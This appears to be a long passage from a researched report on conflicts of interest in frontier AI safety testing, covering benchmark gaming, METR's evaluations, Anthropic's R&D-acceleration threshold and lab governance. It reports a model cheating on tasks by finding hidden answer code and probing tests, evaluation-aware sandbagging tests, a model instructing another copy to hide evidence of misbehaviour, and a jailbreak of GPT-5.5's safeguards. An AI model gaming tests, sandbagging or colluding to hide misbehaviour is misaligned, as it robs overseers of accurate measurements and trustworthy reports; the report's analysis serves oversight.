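The size of the effect is harder to settle. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report simulations in which testing ten versions gains about 100 points, and in another part, testing 20 gains about 50. Arena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Both sides had an interest in the result. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked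 for Cohere, which has models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product.

Arena is probably right that the gain is modest on a site that keeps collecting votes after a model's release. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Most tests for dangerous capabilities have no such correction. The company runs a fixed set of tasks, reports the result and stops, so any bias from choosing among runs stays in the score.

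Private testing also lets a company collect questions from real users with each version and train on them. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model with different amounts of this material. As its share of the training data rose from nothing to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, a company can train towards a test without seeing the exact questions, and the experiment is a fair illustration of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

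### How the tester counts cheating

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and tried to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

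METR calculated the result in three ways, with very different results.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, since the model didn't do the task. But the model may have been able to do the work honestly, so this method can make it look weaker than it is. Leaving the runs out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although someone worried about hacking might reasonably see the cheating as evidence of skill.

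OpenAI handled refusals in Astra's biology tests by using the highest figure. That wouldn't have worked well here, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything near 270 hours.

METR, an outside evaluator, didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's numbers because its own measurement had failed. METR disclosed this and OpenAI's right to review the report before publication.

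An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem. It at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped giving credit for cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

METR also believes that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If so, whoever writes the prompt can lower the model's score without changing the scoring rule, because a prompt that encourages shortcuts leads to more cheating, and the standard method counts each case of cheating as a failure.

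### When testing stops

More computing time usually improves a model's performance, up to a point, and testers often stop before that point. In a simulated network attack, the AI Security Institute raised models' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget, according to OpenAI, which recommends describing such a score as the model's performance at that budget. Epoch increased its FrontierMath budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens.

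Staff also need time, particularly with a new kind of model. METR evaluated o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for 15 days, according to OpenAI's April 2025 system card. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, higher than it had expected from the previous trend. It said it did the evaluation in "a relatively short time" with only simple harnesses, and it expected more elicitation to give higher scores, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

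The o3 case is evidence that METR had little time to test the model, but not that OpenAI gave it less time than before. Some coverage suggested a reduction, but according to a later correction, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR hadn't meant to compare o3 with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

A testing deadline tends to favour the launch, because testers usually miss a dangerous ability by stopping too early. Another week of elicitation can only add to the abilities they have found. A hurried test can also give too high a score, as with GPT-5.4, where extra time for checking lowered a score.

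METR also tested earlier versions of o3, known as checkpoints, although OpenAI said it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final candidates. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while the company said they were nearly identical to the final models. The two versions of o3 that ARC Prize tested were months apart and far from identical, so a company should at least repeat a few of the most important tests on the model it ships. Holding all testing until the final version would lengthen every launch, and some late changes, such as one to a model's tone, probably make little difference to its hacking skills.

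### Models that help to test themselves

Companies now use AI models to build, check and grade the tests they run on AI models. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, then examined the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of human engineers who reviewed the same 286 found 249.

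The largest disagreement was over tests that were too lax. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and the researcher supervising them chose it in 4.1%. Without the human group, OpenAI would have unknowingly left dozens of doubtful tasks in place.

OpenAI had used models in a similar way in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question other models, including its successor GPT-5.2, to find out whether they had memorised the answers. Another model judged how much each one had revealed, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

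Using a model to audit a benchmark creates a different conflict of interest from using a person. The model has no financial stake in the result, but it may have the same blind spots as the model under test, especially if one company trained both on similar data. If neither model detects an easy shortcut in a task, the audit will pass the task, and the model under test will either not use the shortcut or use it without anyone realising.

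A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling it that high scores could block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these tests, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition, which makes the correct answers harder to interpret.

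A model could more easily score low on purpose if it could also edit the harness. There is no evidence that this has happened in an audit. However, the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation included the model trying to instruct another copy to hide evidence of its misbehaviour. That is a good reason not to let a model, or a closely related model, make the final decisions about a test that it will take.

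Removing AI from the process would probably make the tests worse. Five engineers had to read each suspicious SWE-bench Pro task, and few companies will pay for that at every release. The agents also found most of the faults. A company could reduce the conflict of interest by using a competitor's model for the audit and having people recheck a random sample of tasks, including some the agents had passed.

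### Whether capability staff should run the tests

People who build a model often know best how to get results from it. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath when it could run Python code. Epoch, an independent evaluator, got only 11% from the same model in its own harness, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. A safety gate that stopped any model scoring 20% or more would have stopped o3-mini based on OpenAI's result but not Epoch's.

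Other comparisons show how much a harness matters. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier set of SWE-bench tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a later one. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session, so that the model kept the details it needed. An outsider who didn't know about that feature could easily underestimate how dangerous the model was.

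A company that bans its capability team from safety testing may get lower scores and clear more models, which is the opposite of what the ban is for. To address this, OpenAI shares its expertise with outside evaluators. It gives them guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This is a sensible minimum, provided evaluators also use their own harnesses.

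A team that can get a high score may not try to when the score is unwelcome. OpenAI wanted to announce its scores of 25% for o3 and 32% for o3-mini. Cases where success would hurt the company test the argument better. In the case of Astra, OpenAI's own experts supervised a browser attack that helped to delay the model. One example doesn't show that other teams would do the same, particularly if nobody outside were watching.

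Capability staff are also not always the best at elicitation. The AI Security Institute's specialists knew less about GPT-5.5 than the people who trained it, but they knew more about how to attack it. When they tested its safeguards, they found a method that got the model to produce forbidden hacking material in response to every harmful request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a custom harness that made the attack more effective.

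The most sensible arrangement is probably to have capability staff help with elicitation while other people choose the tasks and decide which runs count and when to stop. Those people could also compare the conditions of the safety test with those behind the company's advertised scores. If the launch announcement gives a coding score based on five attempts and a day of computing time, the hacking test should allow at least as much.

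## A case in detail: measuring how fast AI speeds up AI research

Some safety gates depend on how quickly a company's models are improving. Anthropic has such a threshold for automated AI research, because a model that helps build its successor could shorten the time between generations. The company and its overseers would then have less time to find problems in one model before staff start working with the next.

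The same speedup is worth a great deal to Anthropic as a business. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors at that price are largely paying for models that don't exist yet, so research at 2.1 times the old pace would be excellent news for them. But Anthropic set its threshold at 2, so a figure of 1.9 would be more convenient for the people responsible for the safety gate.

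This measurement also relies on capability staff more than a hacking test does. They know which experiments AI has made cheaper and how long the work used to take, and they answer the surveys. Anthropic's main index measures its models' general capability, so it is a shared benchmark too, and any work that raises the models' scores also moves the gating metric.

### The threshold and the index

The threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", appears in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research, rather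 than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Several of these words require judgement. Someone has to decide how long a fast period must last to count as "sustained", and when AI began to contribute "much". "Expect" allows a forecast to trigger the threshold before any measurement does. "Plausibly" means that fairly weak evidence is enough to attribute the speedup to AI.

Anthropic measures the pace with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Indexes of this type assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

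score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the available scores at once. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the two sets of benchmarks.

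The next step is to plot each model's C against its date, fit one line to the earlier period and another to the recent one, and divide the second slope by the first. Few models affect this ratio. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models, each the company's best at the time, and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Its Mythos Preview model was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line. It didn't beat Mythos Preview, so it didn't count as an advance and had no direct effect on the ratio.

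### What Anthropic told the public

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests of the model.

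METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial speed-up short of full automation. The July 2026 threshold covers that case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new wording among the changes to the company's policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse than the old but acceptable. He worried more about the practice of rewriting thresholds. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing.

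The August report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2.

Anthropic was less certain in a private version that it shared with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2 and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

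Anthropic could honestly report that the figure was below 2, since its best estimate was below 2 and it suspected that estimate was too high. But readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3. The omission made the threshold look further away than Anthropic's own staff thought it might be, as one would expect from a company that wants to clear its models. On the other hand, Anthropic gave an outside evaluator the document that revealed the difference, which a company intent on hiding it would be unlikely to do.

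The result also depended on the burden of proof. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it stopped some of the work on the model. If Anthropic had applied the same standard in August, its phrase "it seems plausible" would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

### METR's measurement

METR published two reports on 5 November 2026. For the longer one, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic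 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the published figures are only part of the basis for their conclusions.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The public numbers behind the judgement vary widely.

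| Calculation | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator from Anthropic's private report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. As a rough guide, if 1.9 is the middle of the distribution and the confidence interval shows its spread, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. This calculation understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

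METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a high number. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

### How the baseline moves the verdict

The choice of comparison period can decide the result when the ratio is this close to 2. Suppose a company's index rose at 15 points a year for eight months, then at 10 points a year for the next twelve. Over the whole 20 months it gained 20 points, or 12 a year. If it now gains 23 points a year, its speed-up is 1.5 compared with the first eight months, 2.3 compared with the next twelve, and 1.9 compared with the whole period.

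Anthropic's threshold, as worded, seems to require the last comparison, if eight months is long enough to count as sustained. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Including that stretch in the baseline makes the later increase look larger. METR's 1.9 could therefore be too high for the policy's purposes, even if it accurately compares the two periods.

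The estimate also depends on which models end the series. Mowshowitz reports that the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 included more of the recent internal models. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The extra models, which only Anthropic could supply, made a lasting change in the rate look more likely.

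A model that never launches has no release date, so METR used the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it. To compare internal and public models fairly, analysts need the same kind of date for both. If they date public models by launch and internal ones by first use, the internal models will appear to arrive early and the slope will be too steep.

Two straight lines may also be the wrong shape for the trend. In its study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI compared several alternatives, including one unbroken line, separate lines for models that reason at length and those that don't, and various curves. A jump followed by the old slope can look like a steady acceleration for the first few models, but the two lead to very different forecasts for the year ahead.

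### How the mix of benchmarks moves it

AI systems don't improve equally fast at everything. Suppose a company's models gained 20 points a year in both coding and mathematics before the break, and now gain 44 in coding and 28 in mathematics. The measured speed-up is 1.96 if coding gets 70% of the weight in the index, and 2.04 if it gets 80%. AECI fits a curve instead of averaging the scores, but the choice of benchmarks, which someone at the company has to make, has a similar effect.

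A model can be much more useful for research than its score on a general index suggests. The August report describes one such model, "Model 2", which Anthropic intended only for its own staff. Mowshowitz says it was just 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't given Model 2 many general skills because it didn't need them. If so, the company could greatly speed up its research with a specialised model that barely changed the index.

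Easy benchmarks cause a different problem, because on the S-shaped curve an improvement from 95% to 98% implies more than twice as large a gain in capability as one from 50% to 60%. A few broken tasks near the top of the scale, like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench, could therefore shift a model's position noticeably. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed as a limitation that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated.

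The curve also assumes a particular mix of easy, middling and hard tasks. When METR varied that mix, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst therefore cannot determine from the data alone whether the speed-up is negligible or close to threefold. Someone has to choose which mix to assume, and a person who wants a low estimate can defend a choice that produces one.

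Adding models from other developers lowered METR's estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading. Only the first explanation would help keep Anthropic below its threshold, so it would be better for someone other than Anthropic to choose between them.

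### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR described this estimate as substantially uncertain, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls it tentative. Anthropic's researchers didn't agree on AI's share.

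"Twice as fast" can mean twice the past pace or twice the pace research would have today without AI. With these figures, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, so AI makes research about 1.6 times faster than it would otherwise be. For AI alone to double the pace, at the same 80% share, the total speed-up would have to reach about 2.7. By Benzinga's account, Anthropic's public statement in August compared the work with how fast it would go without AI. Under the policy, as Cotra summarises it, today's total pace is compared with the past, and the question is then whether AI is a plausible cause. A company could therefore truthfully deny that AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, even after its total pace had doubled with AI as a plausible cause.

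A new training method might instead explain the whole acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that to AI coding assistants, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled and then stayed about the same. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

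This fits the public data well and can also explain why the faster pace has lasted. METR answered that the original causes may have faded while AI became the main one. That is possible, but METR's reasons are redacted. An outsider can't reject either account on the published evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but thinks METR's 80% is too high. METR ruled out the computing power used to train models, while Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If AI lets them try more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of 80% is 44%. Tadepalli's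 own estimate is also below half.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Anthropic might never have bought the extra computing power without AI to use it, but the company still had to buy it, and a regulator could limit those purchases. The disagreement probably matters less for the threshold, since a cause that accounts for nearly half of an acceleration is surely a plausible one.

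### Asking the people who are being sped up

Instead of using benchmarks, a lab can ask its capability researchers how much AI helps them. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

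Outsiders have doubted much smaller figures. Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. One interpretation was that Mythos was as valuable as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, considered this very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

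Counting output can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but acknowledged that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Yet a twelvefold speedup in researchers' own work and a doubling of overall progress could both be true. Cotra estimates how much labour would have to speed up to produce that doubling. Progress also comes from training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she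 puts the speedup needed today at around ten times.

That is close to what staff reported, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of Cotra's inputs are rough assumptions, and modest changes to them would give five or twenty. People who enjoy using a tool may also overrate it, and METR's earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Capability staff might exaggerate out of pride or enthusiasm, which would raise a measure of danger. But they might answer more cautiously if they knew a high answer could slow their own work.

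### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In its second November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

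Cotra goes further and thinks the threshold has already been crossed. In her view, METR's two main findings, a doubled pace and a leading role for AI, match the policy's two conditions. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, took no part in the study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Anthropic held that it was close to the threshold but hadn't reached it. In its stock-market filing, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 supports his view that the speedup is hard to pin down.

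Anthropic's incentives don't all favor a low number. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. A high figure would support his argument. The risk of shareholder lawsuits also gave the company's lawyers reason to mention the threshold in the filing.

Cotra is probably right about the second condition, because AI's contribution only has to be plausible. The first is a much closer call. The main estimate is slightly below 2, the baseline may have been too slow, and the comparison with other developers suggests a lower figure. But the policy also counts a speed-up that Anthropic expects, and it comes close to expecting one when it tells investors it may imminently meet a threshold. The published evidence supports no more than METR's "plausible", and a firmer conclusion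 either way would require trusting people who have seen the unpublished evidence.

Anthropic could have avoided some of this argument by specifying in advance the baseline period, the benchmarks, the models that count, and what would happen if the confidence interval included 2. These choices would still have been difficult, but the company would have made them before it knew which ones would keep it below the threshold.

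### What a steady index can hide

AI can be contributing a lot even when the slope is steady. Suppose a lab is running out of easy ideas, so that an index that used to rise by 12 points a year would now rise by only 8 without AI. If AI adds the other 4, the slope doesn't change and the measured speed-up is 1. Yet AI is responsible for a third of the progress and makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A threshold based only on the slope would miss this, although the lab would already depend on its models to maintain its pace.

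Anthropic's threshold would also miss this case, because AI's role matters only once the pace of progress has doubled. A lab in that position could truthfully tell regulators that its progress hadn't accelerated and investors that AI was responsible for a third of that progress.

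## How labs separate testers from developers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to respond to a result such as METR's. Both are co-founders with a stake in the company, so neither could meet the independence standard that Anthropic sets for its outside reviewers.

No company can remove this conflict completely, because somebody has to run the company. But it can divide the work so that the people who build a model don't test it, and the people who test it don't decide on its release. Companies' frontier safety frameworks are fairly specific about who reviews the results and who makes the release decision, but much vaguer about who manages the testers.

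### Who does what under three frameworks

The table compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI column follows the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which seems to be the latest published version. The other two companies have revised their policies since 2025, so entries marked "2025" describe an older version and may be out of date.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
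| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the tests | OpenAI's own team, plus outsiders if the company thinks a release warrants it | Internal subject matter experts, who also draft the risk reports | Google DeepMind; team not stated (2025) |
| Whom the testers report to | Not stated | Not stated (2025) | Not stated (2025) |
| Who reviews the results | Safety Advisory Group | Other internal teams (2025); outside reviewers comment on risk reports | Internal councils (2025) |
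| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils approve the response to an alert (2025) |
| Who can override | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse leadership | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve only if the case relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models | Unclear |
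| What reaches the board | A board committee sees how the process works and can demand reports | The decision, after executives have made it; the trust is told too | Not stated (2025) |
| How staff can object | Report a suspected violation; ask for a summary of the results | Report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report is about the officer (2025) | Not stated (2025) |

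The row on reporting lines is the emptiest, although reporting lines matter a great deal for independence. An outsider can find out who will review a test of hacking ability, but not who sets the tester's bonus.

The Google DeepMind column listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The February 2025 framework gave these only as examples, so it was unclear which would handle a particular model. This was still unclear in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, couldn't establish which body could stop a release independently of the executives. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

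For governance and accountability, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect Anthropic's July policy or OpenAI's later reorganisation.

Two companies with lower grades have more basic problems. At xAI, which got an F, the panel found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Without one, no test score would oblige the company to act, so the testers' independence hardly matters. Meta got a D+. The panel considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but objected that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Staff are unlikely to use a right to object if they have seen the company punish someone for criticising it.

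### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic names the two people who decide, so everyone knows whom to hold responsible. But under the 2025 version of its policy, one of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also received anonymous staff reports of suspected breaches. The company promised to protect staff from retaliation and to give them a way to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members.

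A tester might believe that Anthropic cleared a model after too little elicitation. Because the officer approved the clearance, the complaint is arguably about the officer. But the tester has to see it that way and be willing to bypass the officer, who is a co-founder. Anonymity may not help much if only three or four people know how long the test ran.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have less at stake, but their power to elect directors is better suited to dealing with a pattern of bad decisions over a year or two than to stopping an imminent launch.

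Anthropic and OpenAI also have different rules for the convenient argument that a company can weaken its safeguards because a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with worse ones. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on this argument, it needs approval from its board and the trust, whose members have less at stake. OpenAI's leadership can make the decision itself, but it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released the model and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also publicly admit that it is making the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

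### OpenAI's advisers and their limits

At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. Testers compile the scores, along with anything that might affect how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. It then makes its recommendation to leadership.

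The group has some authority. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI could cause severe harm and guide the choice of tests. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. It can also consult independent experts.

But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for a year, and leadership may reappoint them. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

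The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. Its summary gives no example of an override, but even an unused power can be a problem, since advisers who expect to be overruled may not object. Removing the power would probably achieve less than it seems to, because the group's members are leaders within OpenAI with other responsibilities there, and one who blocked two launches might not be reappointed. If the group's decisions became binding, the pressure now placed on its recommendations would shift to the choice of its members.

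There is also a case for leaving the final decision with one person. If a committee of eight approves a dangerous release, each member can blame the other seven. A chief executive who rejects the committee's advice is plainly responsible for the result. This arrangement works only if someone with power over the chief executive learns of the rejection.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leaders' decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the Preparedness Framework does not explicitly require leaders to tell the committee each time they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI does promise to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive material. An employee could therefore discover an override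 and report it before the committee asks about it.

Material changes to the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the safety committee and to the board of directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. However, both boards receive the changes "for oversight", and OpenAI's legal department runs the process.

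All of these checks begin after somebody has written a report. If the Capabilities Report on the invented 40-task hacking test gave only the score of 17, the advisory group might recommend no further action. The chief executive would then have nothing to override, and the board committee would have no reason to ask questions. The framework tells testers to use the best available harness, the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but others can't easily tell whether they did so unless the advisory group examines the method as well as the score.

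### The industry's own advice

In addition to the usual separation of testers from developers, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies may want to separate the people who conduct assessments from those who make the final decisions, so that technical experts can consider safety "without being directly subject to project pressures". It also wants the decision-makers to be clearly accountable, because otherwise responsibility can spread across so many teams that nobody has it.

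This is sensible but limited. A manager who wants a particular answer can still pressure a tester who doesn't make the final decision. The Forum's guidance on separating duties doesn't cover who sets the testers' pay or whether they can take a dispute outside their reporting line. It also words most of its advice as things developers "may" do. The Forum represents the companies that would have to follow the advice, so stronger wording was perhaps unlikely.

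One of its suggestions is preregistration, in which testers write down the questions, test procedure, scoring rules and planned analysis before an assessment. This would make it harder to choose a convenient result. In the invented test, they would have to commit to the number of attempts and how to treat refusals before seeing whether the model scored 17 or 24.

The Forum warns that preregistration can be undesirable because testers often discover problems in a new method only while using it. The concern is fair, since OpenAI had to build a new version of ExploitBench after Astra solved a task by recalling a different flaw. Testers bound to a rigid plan would have kept the doubtful score. They could get most of the benefit of preregistration by recording the date and reason for each later change, so that reviewers could see whether the changes kept moving the score in the same direction.

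The Forum also explains why testers and developers need to work together. During training, they can track easy-to-run benchmarks for early signs of a large jump in ability. If scores rise sharply, the company can tighten security before anyone uses the model. An unexpectedly low score may also be worth investigating, because it can indicate a broken test or a model that is underperforming on purpose. Testers who had no contact with the developers until the end of training would miss most of these signs.

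### OpenAI's reorganisation

OpenAI moved its testers closer to its researchers in the summer of 2026. On 10 July, Wired reported that the company was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Stan (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became the interim replacement for Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, whose work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities.

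One executive was now responsible both for research and for tests that could delay it. How much this changed is unclear. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, so the earlier separation may not have been very strong.

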